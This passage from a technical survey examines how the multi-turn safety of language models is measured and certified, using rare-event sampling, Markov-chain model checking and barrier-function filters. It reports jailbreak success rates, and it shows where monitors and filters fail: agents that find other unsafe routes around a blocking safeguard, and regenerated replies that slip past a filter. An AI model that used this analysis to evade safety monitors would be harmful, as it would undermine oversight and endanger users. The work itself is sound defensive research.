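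Angell and colleagues outline a multi-turn version as future work. It would need a user simulator to write the messages, and the correction factor would become a product of one ratio per turn. Much of the saving could then disappear, because such a product can have high variance. For example, if the ratios are independent and each has mean 1 and variance 1, their product over five turns has variance $2^5-1=31$.

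Another approach, splitting, devotes more computation to partial outputs that seem to be heading towards a harmful result. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause a set of replies at several points, copy such replies and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a smaller weight, which keeps the estimate correct on average however the researchers choose what to copy. On one test prompt, where a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts, their best version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. The same method could in principle branch a conversation after each turn, but this work also keeps the prompt fixed. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise steers generation towards harmful outputs, to prove lower bounds above zero on their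 probability where plain sampling typically cannot.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, vary the prompt instead. They note that automated red-teaming finds extreme failures but loses track of how probable they are. Their method keeps the probability by raising the bar in steps. It samples prompts from a defined distribution, keeps those with the most severe results, explores variations of them and repeats. The probability of the final event is the product of the shares that pass each step:

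$$\Pr(F_m)=\Pr(F_1)\prod_{j=2}^{m}\Pr(F_j\mid F_{j-1}).$$

If one prompt in ten passes each of six steps, the final event has a probability of one in a million, and a few thousand samples, rather than 3.7 million, may be enough to estimate it. Eshra and colleagues applied the method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. They looked for excessively long or repetitive replies to single prompts and did not test for harmful content or use multi-turn conversations. The estimates changed considerably with the prompt distribution, and the researchers advise against reading them as rates in actual use.

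Raising the threshold in steps works only if there are intermediate results between failure and success. Reply length is ideal because every extra token counts as progress. An escalation attack may also provide intermediate results if the replies become gradually more specific. But if the model refuses in the same way until the user finds exactly the right approach, early results don't show where to look next.

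*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses this worst case, in which a model behaves unsafely only on a hidden set of trigger inputs, placed at random so that any given input belongs to it with probability $\varepsilon$. A tester who makes $m$ queries finds a trigger with probability at most $m\varepsilon$, even if each query depends on all the earlier replies. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, a tester who makes 368 queries has at most a 0.04% chance of finding a trigger, while an attacker who already knows one needs only a single query.

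Real models are probably easier to search than this, since attacks that adapt to a model's replies were among the strongest in earlier tests. Adaptive sampling can therefore raise the lower bound on what an adversary can achieve, sometimes by a lot. An upper bound must cover messages that nobody sampled, so it requires either assumptions about the model or a worst-case proof over a defined set of messages.

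## Bounds over many turns and checks on simplified models

Two other approaches aim to support stronger claims than sampling can. The first establishes how safe a single turn is against every message in a defined set, then extends the result to many turns. The second replaces the assistant with a probabilistic model that has few enough states for a computer to follow every path.

### Multiplying one-turn guarantees

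Suppose an analyst knows that, from every safe state and for every permitted message, the next state is safe with probability at least $p$. The conversation then stays safe for $k$ turns with probability at least

$$p^k.$$

The bound holds even if the turns are dependent and the user chooses each message after reading the replies, because $p$ covers the worst safe state and the worst permitted message.

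If $p=0.95$, the bound is 0.60 at ten turns, 0.36 at 20 and 0.08 at 50. To guarantee 90% safety, an assistant needs a worst-case safety per turn of about 99% over ten turns and about 99.8% over 50.

Some of this decline comes from assuming the worst state at every turn. In the toy conversation with chance, pressing on worked with probability 0.9 in A, 0.5 in B and 0.2 in C. Only C leads directly to U, so $p=0.8$ and the bound for three turns is 0.51. But a user who starts in A reaches U in three turns only if all three steps work, which happens 9% of the time, so the true probability of staying safe is 0.91.

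An average safety rate cannot replace $p$. If each turn fails 5% of the time on average, and nobody knows how the failures are related, the chance of at least one failure in ten turns could be as high as 50%, so the guaranteed chance of ten safe turns is 0.50 instead of 0.60. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) takes this cautious approach to agents whose safeguards, such as detectors for personal data, sometimes fail. Its upper limits on the probability of a policy violation hold however the failures are correlated.

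### Conversation modes

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, from August 2026, tries to improve on $p^k$. It also proves that no better bound holds for every system, because $p^k$ is exact when each turn is safe with the same probability regardless of the user's message and the earlier turns. A better bound therefore needs more information about the system.

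The paper's method, MTCR, looks for that information by sorting conversations into modes, which are groups with similar embeddings. It uses two kinds of numbers:

- for each mode, the lowest probability that the next state is safe and still in that mode;
- for each possible change of mode, the lowest probability that the conversation is safe afterwards.

MTCR multiplies one such number per turn to get a bound for each sequence of modes, then uses the worst sequence's bound as the final bound. If modes overlap, it also divides by the largest number of modes that share a state.

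In the paper's example, a conversation has 20 turns, three of which change the mode. With a safety probability of 0.98 for each turn within a mode and 0.7 for each change, the bound is $0.98^{17}\times0.7^3$, or 0.24. The paper compares this with $0.9^{20}$, or 0.12, and concludes that using modes doubles the guarantee.

The two sides of this comparison describe different systems. Every safe state belongs to some mode. If the next state is both safe and in the same mode with probability at least 0.98, it is safe with at least that probability. So $p$ cannot be 0.9, and the simple bound is at least $0.98^{20}$, or about 0.67.

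The definitions leave one way to avoid this problem. A mode may restrict which messages belong to it, so the dangerous messages could all be ones that change the mode. The bound would then depend heavily on the limit of three changes, but the user decides how often to change the subject. If all 20 turns change the mode, the bound falls to $0.7^{20}$, which is less than 0.001.

### What safety persistence adds

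MTCR's second idea concerns the safety margin $\Delta(s)$, the distance between a state and the unsafe region. A system is $(\alpha,\beta)$-persistent if, from every safe state and against every permitted user, the next state $s'$ satisfies

$$\Pr\bigl(s'\text{ is safe and }\Delta(s')\ge(1-\alpha)\Delta(s)\bigr)\ \ge\ \beta.$$

For example, with $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=0.98$, the conversation stays safe and keeps at least four fifths of its margin in at least 98% of cases. The paper proves that a persistent system stays safe for $k$ turns with probability at least $\beta^k$, and presents this bound as an improvement whenever $\beta>p$.

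That condition can never hold. A conversation that stays safe and keeps its margin has stayed safe, so for every safe state and every permitted message

$$\beta\ \le\ \Pr(\text{safe and margin kept})\ \le\ \Pr(\text{safe}).$$

Since $p$ is the lowest value the right-hand side can take, $\beta\le p$ and $\beta^k\le p^k$. The theorem is true, but its bound is never better than the simple one. The paper claims that, for a target of 90% safety, $\beta=0.98$ guarantees this for five turns while $p=0.9$ guarantees it for only one. But if $\beta$ is 0.98, then $p$ is at least 0.98, so the simple bound also guarantees five turns.

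A margin could help, because a conversation far from the unsafe region may be less likely to fail on the next turn. A theorem that used this would need a probability that varies with the margin, but $\beta$ is a single number for all safe states.

The claimed gain must therefore come from the estimates. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the paper's estimates are 0.79 for $\beta$ and 0.78 for $p$, which give 0.31 and 0.29 at five turns. The exact value of $\beta$ could not exceed that of $p$. However, $\beta$ is estimated from 100 samples per mode, and a rate near 0.8 measured on 100 samples has a standard error of four percentage points, so a one-point difference could easily be chance.

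The estimation procedure even suggests a higher value for $p$. Because it sets the margin requirement so that about 5% of the safe replies fail it, an estimate of 0.79 for $\beta$ implies that about 83% of the same replies were safe. With $p = 0.83$, the simple bound is 0.39 at five turns, higher than the 0.36 that the full method certifies for this model.

That 0.36 comes from a formula combining modes and persistence. Write $\rho_j$ for the safety within mode $j$, $n_j$ for the number of turns spent there and $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ for the safety of each change. With $\tau$ changes and no overlap between modes, the combined bound for one sequence is

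$$\beta^k\prod_j\left(\frac{\rho_j}{\beta}\right)^{n_j}\prod\rho_{\text{tr}}\;=\;\beta^{\tau}\prod_j\rho_j^{\,n_j}\prod\rho_{\text{tr}},$$

because the $n_j$ add up to $k-\tau$. The right-hand side is the bound from modes alone, multiplied by $\beta^\tau$. As $\beta$ is at most 1, combining the two ideas cannot raise the bound. Yet the paper reports 0.34 for modes alone, 0.31 for persistence alone and 0.36 for the combination, an order that its own formula rules out if all three use the same estimates.

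### Certified safety against measured safety

The researchers tested MTCR on six models, with prompts about violence, illegal activities and hate speech. They compared the certified bounds with the share of 100 conversations in which every reply was safe, according to a judge that looked for refusal phrases and unsafe keywords.

| Model | Certified, 5 turns | Measured under Crescendo-style attack, 5 turns | Certified, 10 turns | Measured under Crescendo-style attack, 10 turns |
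|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 78% | 0.32 | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.51 | 74% | 0.28 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.44 | 65% | 0.22 | 49% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40 | 62% | 0.18 | 45% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.36 | 55% | 0.13 | 38% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.28 | 46% | 0.08 | 30% |

Measured safety was higher than the certified bound in every case, but the attack was a weak test. It followed fixed templates with a few random character edits, instead of adapting to the model's replies as the original Crescendo does. For conversations of more than five turns, the researchers added harmless messages before the escalation began.

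In the tests by Hu and colleagues, a tactic from human red-teaming succeeded against GPT-4o on 72.5% of goals. The model therefore stayed safe on only 27.5%, below the 32% that MTCR certifies for ten turns. This doesn't contradict the certificate, which covers only small character edits to a given message. MTCR's main tests allowed five edits. LLaMA-2's bound at five turns rises to 0.49 with three edits and falls to 0.24 with seven. The MTCR paper acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't cover rephrasing and escalation, the attacks that motivate it.

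Even for character edits, the method doesn't establish a worst case. The definition requires the lowest probability of a safe reply over all permitted edits and all states in the mode, but the researchers estimated safety within a mode as the share of safe replies across 100 random edits. The certified numbers are therefore closer to sampled averages, which can hide a rare edit that always produces an unsafe reply.

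Randomized smoothing, the technique MTCR borrows, normally gets its guarantee by changing the system as well as testing it. SmoothLLM, a defence for single prompts, sends the model several randomly edited copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the outcomes. This works against attacks that depend on an exact string of odd characters, because a few edits break the string. According to *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), SmoothLLM's certificate applies only to attacks concentrated in a fragile suffix of this kind.

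In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) also find that the original condition rarely holds in practice. They replace it with a probabilistic condition that allows a small chance of the attack surviving the edits, and they estimate that chance from measured attack success. However, an escalation attack has no fragile suffix for the edits to destroy.

### Reachability in a finite chain

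The $p^k$ bound was loose in the toy conversation because it ignored how long a user needs to reach state C. A discrete-time Markov chain includes this information. It consists of a finite set of states and, for each state, the probability of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state.

Take three states: neutral, sensitive and unsafe.

| From | To neutral | To sensitive | To unsafe |
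|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Sensitive | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let $x_k$ be the probability of reaching the unsafe state within $k$ turns from neutral, and $y_k$ the same from sensitive. Both are zero for $k=0$, and each further turn gives

$$x_k=0.8\,x_{k-1}+0.2\,y_{k-1},\qquad y_k=0.3\,x_{k-1}+0.6\,y_{k-1}+0.1.$$

| Turns | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
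| From neutral | 0% | 2% | 4.8% | 11.0% | 25.6% |
| From sensitive | 10% | 16% | 20.2% | 26.5% | 38.8% |

A conversation that starts in neutral therefore stays safe for ten turns with probability 0.74. The lowest probability of staying safe for one turn is 0.9, so the simple bound would guarantee only $0.9^{10}$, or 0.35. With no limit on turns, every conversation in this chain eventually becomes unsafe, after an average of 30 turns if it starts in neutral.

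Programs called probabilistic model checkers do such calculations exactly for much larger chains. The analyst states the question in a formal language, usually probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). For example, the formula $P_{\le0.05}[\mathbf F\,\text{unsafe}]$ means that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 5%. The letter $\mathbf F$ stands for "eventually", and $\mathbf G$ for "always".

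This chain does not model an adversary, because its probabilities average over what users do. Suppose users press on half the time and chat harmlessly otherwise. Pressing on moves the conversation from neutral to sensitive with probability 0.4 and from sensitive to unsafe with probability 0.2, and never moves it back towards neutral. Harmless chat never moves the conversation closer to unsafe, and it returns a sensitive conversation to neutral with probability 0.6. Averaging the two gives the table above. But a user who always presses on reaches the unsafe state within ten turns 79% of the time, compared with 26% in the averaged chain.

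To calculate the 79%, the analyst has to separate the two kinds of message. A Markov decision process does this by giving each choice its own transition probabilities. The recursion then takes the maximum over the user's choices instead of an average, as in the attacker's version of the recursion for $V$.

A simple Markov chain can closely match real chats, at least on average. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked models a question and then sent the same follow-up, such as "Think again", nine times. They fitted a chain with two states, correct and incorrect, to 80% of the questions and used it to predict accuracy on the rest. At the tenth turn on a set of mathematics questions, the predicted accuracy was off by 0.38 percentage points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

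The result is encouraging for turn-level models, but the user in this experiment never adapted, and the property was harmless. A good prediction of average accuracy also doesn't show that the current answer is a sufficient state for each conversation. The model may keep its correct answer on easy questions and switch back and forth on others.

### Enumerating what a model might write

A language model's own output is a Markov chain if each state is the whole text so far, and the model supplies all the transition probabilities. This chain has too many states to check directly. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) reduces the number by following only the most likely next tokens. At each step, the paper's tool, LLMChecker, keeps tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold $\alpha$ or their number reaches a limit $k$.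 It sends the remaining probability to a separate end state and passes the chain to a model checker.

They checked short continuations of phrases such as "The player won because" for gendered words, sentiment, readability and copied text. Given the opening words of the novel *Lolita*, Gemma-7B had a 33% probability of producing five tokens that closely matched the original, compared with 6% for the smaller Gemma-2B. The tool computes these probabilities exactly, without sampling error, for the part of the tree that it keeps.

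Even five tokens can require a lot of computation, though. For Mistral-7B, with up to 15 branches per step, one chain had about 260,000 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check.

Omitting branches can also change the result. In a two-token test on Gemma-2B, limiting the tree to nine branches per step reduced it from 9,637 states to 499, but also lowered the probability of male-gendered words from 0.005 to 0.004. Results of zero need particularly careful interpretation. Gemma-7B scored zero for both male- and female-gendered words, but the researchers note that it had produced no useful output for that phrase.

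These tests involve no adversary or dialogue. Each result applies only to one starting phrase, and replacing "player" with "athlete" or "champ" changed the probabilities considerably. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies PCTL checking to models that choose a series of actions, but only if each choice depends solely on a description of the current situation. This restriction makes the calculation manageable by leaving out the history that multi-turn attacks depend on.

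In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of tree to harmful requests. Their tree keeps at most two tokens per step and stops after eight steps, so it has at most 256 complete paths. A language model judges whether each path is harmful, and the method adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones. They tested four open models on requests from JailbreakBench, a standard collection, first as written and then inside 18 known jailbreak templates.

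| Model | Direct request: most likely reply harmful | Direct request: harmful probability in the tree | With templates: requests that ever produced a harmful reply | With templates: highest harmful probability in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |

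In the tree, about a fifth of Mistral-7B's probability lies on paths that the judge labeled harmful, which distinguishes it from the other three models. A tester who recorded only the most likely reply would see no difference in safety among the four.

These figures don't set an upper limit on harm. If the two most likely tokens together have a probability of 90% at each step, the tree keeps only $0.9^8$, or 43%, of the total probability of eight-token continuations. The rest goes to a state labelled "unknown". If such a tree gives a harmful probability of 0.2%, the true value could be anywhere from 0.2% to about 57%.

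Eight tokens are also too few for a detailed harmful answer, so the judge has to predict from the opening whether the full reply will be harmful. Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 full replies for each of 540 combinations of request and template, and had a different model judge them. Combinations with a higher harmful probability in the tree still tended to produce more harmful replies, with rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.73.

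A high probability in the tree does not reliably indicate that a particular prompt will work. When the researchers used this probability to guide an automated search against Llama-3.1-8B, 58.3% of searches found at least one successful prompt. When they also used it to choose the final prompt from each search, only 24.1% of those prompts succeeded.

Kapoor and colleagues model an adversary as a search over prompts. They define a model's susceptibility after $q$ queries as the highest harmful probability among the prompts the attacker has tried. This maximum never decreases as the attacker tries more prompts, and it is a lower bound on what a better search would find. Each prompt starts a new exchange, so the measure doesn't cover an attacker who builds on the model's earlier replies.

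### Learning a chain from agent traces

Another way to get a small chain is to choose a few facts about the situation and estimate the transition probabilities from recorded behaviour. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that act in the world. In one example, a household agent must not stay out of the kitchen too long while the stove is on. The state records whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. In the recorded runs, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on at 31 of 184 steps, so that transition has a probability of 16.85% in the chain.

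While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up the agent's current state and calculates the probability that it will stay safe. If the probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The researchers tested both responses on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
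| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping early nearly eliminates unsafe runs, but it also prevents the agent from completing most tasks. Warning the agent keeps it far more useful and still removes about two thirds of the unsafe behaviour.

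In driving simulations, a strict threshold of 0.7 gave warnings up to 38.66 seconds before a collision, but it also raised an alarm in every safe run. A threshold of 0.3 raised no false alarms, but some of its warnings came less than half a second before the collision.

The chains in these experiments come from only 30 recorded runs per task or scenario. To keep rare events possible, the household version adds one imaginary observation to every permitted transition. Suppose the agent has visited a state three times, and four transitions lead out of it, one of them to danger. Even if the agent has never taken the dangerous transition, the estimated probability of that transition is $1/(3+4)$, or 14%, which is enough to trigger a monitor with a threshold of 0.9. The household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the calculated probability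 is within ten percentage points of the true value.

More runs would not correct a badly chosen state. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) sorted the situations of office and computing agents into five risk levels, from safe to violated, and estimated a chain over these levels from 285 runs. In the combined data, a "mild" situation led to a violation within five steps 46.3% of the time, and a "critical" one only 29.5% of the time. This happened because the state left out the type of task, and mild situations occurred mostly in communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation. Within each type of task, higher risk levels were more dangerous, as expected.

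Using a separate chain for each type of task fixed that problem, and a monitor based on these chains caught 94.7% of violations in new runs, with false alarms in 11.8% of safe ones. A statistical test still rejected the assumption that the next risk level depends only on the present one. Also using the two previous levels raised the accuracy of next-step predictions from 75.3% to 83.6%.

The paper's statement that every agent will eventually violate safety also needs careful interpretation. It follows from modeling risk as a chain in which each level can lead to a higher one and violations are permanent. In the recorded system administration tasks, only 4% of runs ended in a violation.

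Neither ProbGuard nor SafetyDrift models an adversary. Both estimate their chains from agents doing assigned tasks, so their probabilities are averages, like the 26% in the three-state example. A user who deliberately steers the agent could make an unsafe outcome much more likely.

The agent's behaviour can also change once a monitor intervenes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies on agent verification, describes one study in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A chain estimated from unmonitored runs may contain few or no examples of those routes.

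## Learned value functions and barrier functions

A computer could follow every path through the chains above because each situation was described by only a few facts. If a conversation is instead described by a vector of 768 numbers, a table of values with only ten grid points per number would need $10^{768}$ entries. *MADR* (2025), a paper on robot safety, notes that grid methods can compute the exact value function but are intractable in high dimensions. Engineers therefore train a neural network to estimate the value from examples.

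A trained network returns a number for any state, but without the proof that elimination provides. What the number means also depends on whose choices the training accounted for. In the toy conversation, state A had a value of 3 with a cooperative user and −1 with an attacker, so two perfectly trained networks could classify the same transcript in opposite ways.

### Predicting an offensive continuation

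Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, apply backward reachability to the tokens of a single reply. Their method, BRT-Align, takes its name from the backward reachable tube. The state $z_t$ is the model's activations at layer 20 for the latest token, and the model always picks the most likely next token. The safety margin is

$$\ell(z_t)=0.5-c(y_0,\dots,y_t),$$

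where $c$ is the probability that the text so far is offensive, according to a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. The failure set contains the states with $\ell\le0$.

The value of a state is the smallest margin still to come before the reply ends at token $T$:

$$V(z_t)=\min_{t\le\tau\le T}\ell(z_\tau).$$

This formula computes the value when no controller intervenes, although the paper first defines a tube of states from which the reply fails whatever corrections a controller makes. The user's prompt sets the initial state, and the user has no further moves. A negative value therefore predicts that this model, given this prompt and no intervention, will write something the classifier labels offensive.

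To train the network, Karnik and Bansal use a discounted version of the recursion for $V$:

$$V(z_t)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t)+\gamma\min\bigl(\ell(z_t),V(z_{t+1})\bigr),\qquad V(z_T)=\ell(z_T).$$

With $\gamma=1$ this is the ordinary recursion. A slightly lower $\gamma$ makes the learning converge but gives distant failures less weight. Suppose the margin is 0.4 until the last token, where it drops to −0.2. The discounted value $k$ tokens before the end is $0.4-0.6\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=0.99$ it is negative for the last 40 tokens before the failure, and with $\gamma=0.9$ for only the last three. A variant that needs less compute skips the recursion and trains the network to predict the final margin $\ell(z_T)$ from every earlier state.

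The monitor raises an alarm when $V(z_t)\le0$. The steering rule intervenes when the value is no higher than a threshold $\alpha$. The program then samples small changes $\epsilon$ to the activations, up to a fixed size $R$, and applies the one that leads to the highest value:

$$u_t=\arg\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le R}V(z_t+\epsilon).$$

The filter does nothing above the threshold, so control engineers call such a filter "least restrictive". The steering results show that many replies with $V\le0$ can still be steered to a safe completion, so the harmful completion that the paper calls inevitable at that point is inevitable only without steering. The table gives results for the version trained with the recursion, averaged over three test collections.

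| Model | First correct alarm, at token | Offensive replies made inoffensive | Same, best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.8 | 84.8% | 33.4% |
| Llama2-7b | 10.2 | 73.1% | 48.4% |
| Ministral-8B | 11.8 | 69.4% | 38.0% |
| Falcon-7B | 7.4 | 54.0% | 29.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.3 | 67.4% | 40.4% |

The monitor also raises many false alarms. On Llama2-7b it caught 98.5% of the offensive replies but flagged 25.0% of the inoffensive ones. If 14% of replies are offensive, as they were for this model on one test collection, about six in ten alarms are false. The variant that needs less compute flagged only 16.0% of the inoffensive replies, but it usually raised the alarm later.

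The same classifier defines failure, supplies the training labels and scores the steered replies. Steering can therefore succeed by producing text that the classifier rates favorably, even if it makes no sense. In one published example, Llama2-7b's steered continuation invites the reader to imagine being a snowstorm. On all five models, steering produced lower similarity between prompt and reply, the paper's measure of coherence, than either earlier method.

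Offensive language is also a poor proxy for the harm that escalation attacks aim at. One test set consists of 3,000 jailbreak prompts written as harmful instructions, yet the classifier counted only 0.4% to 4.1% of the unsteered replies as failures. Some models may have refused, but polite, accurate instructions for doing something dangerous would also have passed. Karnik and Bansal list jailbreaks among the harms their experiments do not cover and leave tests against adaptive adversaries to future work.

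### Barriers on activations

A value function predicts the worst moment to come, whereas a barrier function limits how fast the margin may shrink now. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, train a network $b$ to be positive on a model's activations during safe replies and negative during unsafe ones. If $h_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$, their controller requires, to a first approximation,

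$$b(h_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,b(h_t).$$

With $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, a positive $b$ can shrink by at most a fraction $\alpha$ per token, so it never falls below zero. The definition of safety persistence uses the same inequality for its margin. If $b$ is already negative, the violation must shrink by at least a fraction $\alpha$ per token. Halving the violation takes at most 69 tokens with $\alpha=0.01$ and at most seven with $\alpha=0.1$.

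Only the defender acts in this model. Tran and colleagues prove that the set where $b\ge0$ is locally invariant, assuming that the controller can push the activations in any direction and that a linear approximation holds over one token. They note that this guarantee concerns the activations and is useful only if $b$ correctly separates safe text from unsafe text. The training labels make that separation difficult because they mark every token of an unsafe reply as unsafe, including any harmless words at the start.

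The average success rate of nine kinds of single-turn attack ranged from 6.1% to 51.2% across four models without a defence, and was at most 1.3% on each model with BarrierSteer.

### A barrier for whole turns

The neural barrier function of Hu and colleagues works on turns, which makes it the closest of these methods to the multi-turn question. A ready-made embedding model turns the user's $k$-th message into a vector $u_k$ and the reply into a vector $z_k$. Two small networks, $f$ and $g$, then model the dialogue:

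$$x_k=f(x_{k-1},u_k),\qquad z_k=g(x_k,u_k),\qquad x_0=0.$$

The state $x_k$ is a list of 768 numbers. Training adjusts both networks so that $g$ predicts the embeddings of recorded replies. These replies came from four kinds of multi-turn attack on GPT-3.5-turbo, and GPT-4o scored each one from 1 (safe) to 5 (unsafe). Only a score of 5 counts as a failure.

A third network, the safety predictor, estimates how likely each score is for the reply to a given message. Its output is

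$$h(x_{k-1},u_k)=\Pr(\text{score }5)-\max_{j\le4}\Pr(\text{score }j).$$

$h$ uses the opposite sign convention from $V$, so a negative value means safe. If the predictor gives score 5 a probability of 0.4 and no other score more than 0.3, then $h$ is at least 0.1 and the message counts as dangerous.

The barrier function takes the worst case over $\mathcal U_{k-1}$, the set of all messages a user might reasonably send at turn $k$, and adds a safety allowance $\eta\ge0$:

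$$\phi_k(x)=\max_{u\in\mathcal U_{k-1}}h(x,u)+\eta.$$

In this model the user moves and the assistant's way of replying is fixed, as in the definition of the invariance kernel. The paper's theorem says that the assistant is invariantly safe if two inequalities hold at every turn:

$$\phi_k(x_{k-1})<0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{u\in\mathcal U_{k-1}}\phi_{k+1}\bigl(f(x_{k-1},u)\bigr)<0.$$

The first means that no message can produce an unsafe reply now, and the second means that no message can produce one on the next turn, whatever the user sends now.

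When the system runs, it calculates $h$ for the message the user actually sent, without computing either maximum, and blocks the message if $h+\eta\ge0$.

### What the filter achieved

These are the results on GPT-4o for three settings of the allowance. The last row gives the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge that contains no attacks.

| | No filter | $\eta=0$ | $\eta=0.0001$ | $\eta=0.001$ |
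|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 60.0% | 21.0% | 19.0% | 3.5% |
| Crescendo | 56.5% | 48.5% | 48.0% | 26.0% |
| Human red-teaming tactic | 72.5% | 64.5% | 68.0% | 32.5% |
| MMLU score | 87.0 | 85.1 | 84.1 | 62.7 |

The strictest setting also cut Crescendo's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 21.5% to 12.0%. Among newer models, the rate fell from 35.0% to 15.0% on GPT-5 but only from 37.0% to 30.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

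The filter protected best against ActorAttack. At $\eta=0$ it prevented about two thirds of that attack's successes on GPT-4o but only one in seven of Crescendo's. Stopping more than half of Crescendo's successes required the setting that lowered GPT-4o's MMLU score by 24 points. The same setting lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 66.00 to 46.65. Because the researchers counted blocked questions as wrong, the filter must have blocked about 29% of the questions Llama would have answered correctly, and about 28% of those GPT-4o would have.

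Moving the threshold on $h$, a difference between probabilities, by only 0.001 can have such a large effect if many messages lie within about 0.001 of zero, because the change reclassifies all of them. In one published conversation, $h$ was about −0.6 for the first two messages, −0.0010 and −0.0011 for the next two, −0.22 for the fifth and 0.0002 for the sixth, which the filter blocked. The values did not rise steadily as the attack progressed, so a value near zero is a poor measure of how many turns remain.

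Hu and colleagues recommend $\eta=0.0005$ for practical use, half the value used for their main results. On Llama-3-8B, raising $\eta$ from 0.0006 to 0.001 lowered the MMLU score by another nine points, while ActorAttack's success rate stayed at 4.0%. They report this finer comparison only for ActorAttack, the attack the filter handles best.

Honest users are affected less on some other tests than on MMLU. At the strictest setting, refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding questions rose from 7.8% to 9.6% on Llama-3-8B, and from 5.2% to 12.2% on GPT-5. The paper attributes the larger losses on MMLU to its questions, which arrive without context and don't resemble the training conversations.

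### Why attacks succeed despite the theorem

The theorem guarantees safety for the learned model of the dialogue. The guarantee extends to the real dialogue only if several assumptions hold, which is why Crescendo can still succeed on 26% of goals.

The most important assumption concerns the maximum over messages. Nobody can list every reasonable message, so the paper adds a corollary, which assumes that the messages in recorded attacks are already the worst possible ones, for the current turn and the next. Checking the recorded message is then the same as checking all of them, but only because the corollary assumes that no possible attack is worse than the known ones. The paper's experiments suggest how much depends on the training attacks. When the researchers left ActorAttack and the human tactic out of the training data, ActorAttack succeeded on 17.5% of goals for Llama-3-8B. The rate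 without a filter was 42.5%, so the predictor had learned something that carries over to unfamiliar attacks.

The learned dynamics also leave out the model's actual replies. The state $x_k$ depends only on the previous state and the user's message, so, like DeepContext's summary, it can't distinguish a refusal from compliance. Because the researchers trained $f$ and $g$ on GPT-3.5-turbo, a filter protecting GPT-5 or Claude still predicts how GPT-3.5-turbo would have replied. The filter transfers surprisingly well, but the theorem doesn't establish how well it should.

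Even a perfect safety predictor would let some attacks through. A negative $h$ means only that some safe score is more likely than score 5, but the proof assumes that the reply is then certain to be safe. If score 5 has a probability of 0.30 and scores 1 and 2 have 0.35 each, $h$ is −0.05 and the message passes, although 30% of replies are unsafe. A user who regenerates the reply ten times has a 97% chance ($1-0.7^{10}$) of getting at least one unsafe reply.

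The theorem itself has a further problem, because it requires its two inequalities to hold only at the states that one given conversation visits. Suppose a user in the original toy conversation stays in A by easing off at every turn. From A, the next message can lead only to A, B or R, and no message from any of these states leads to U. Both inequalities therefore hold at every turn, yet a user in A who presses on three times gets the unsafe answer. To establish invariance, the inequalities would have to hold at every state the user could reach.

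A filter that can refuse at any turn doesn't need invariance. Like the defender who may refuse anywhere, it only has to detect the last step before U and block it. Its protection therefore depends entirely on whether the predictor detects that step. If the predictor's error never exceeded $\eta$, the true value of $h$ would be negative for every message that passed. The strictest setting allows for an error of a tenth of a percentage point. The same predictor, used to detect harmful prompts, reached F1 scores of 0.57 to 0.81 on three test collections, so its real errors are often far larger.

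Robotics offers a more careful way to handle errors in a model, which is to treat them as an opponent. The recursion in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) is

$$V(x)=\min\Bigl(g(x),\ \max_{u}\min_{d}V\bigl(f(x,u,d)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

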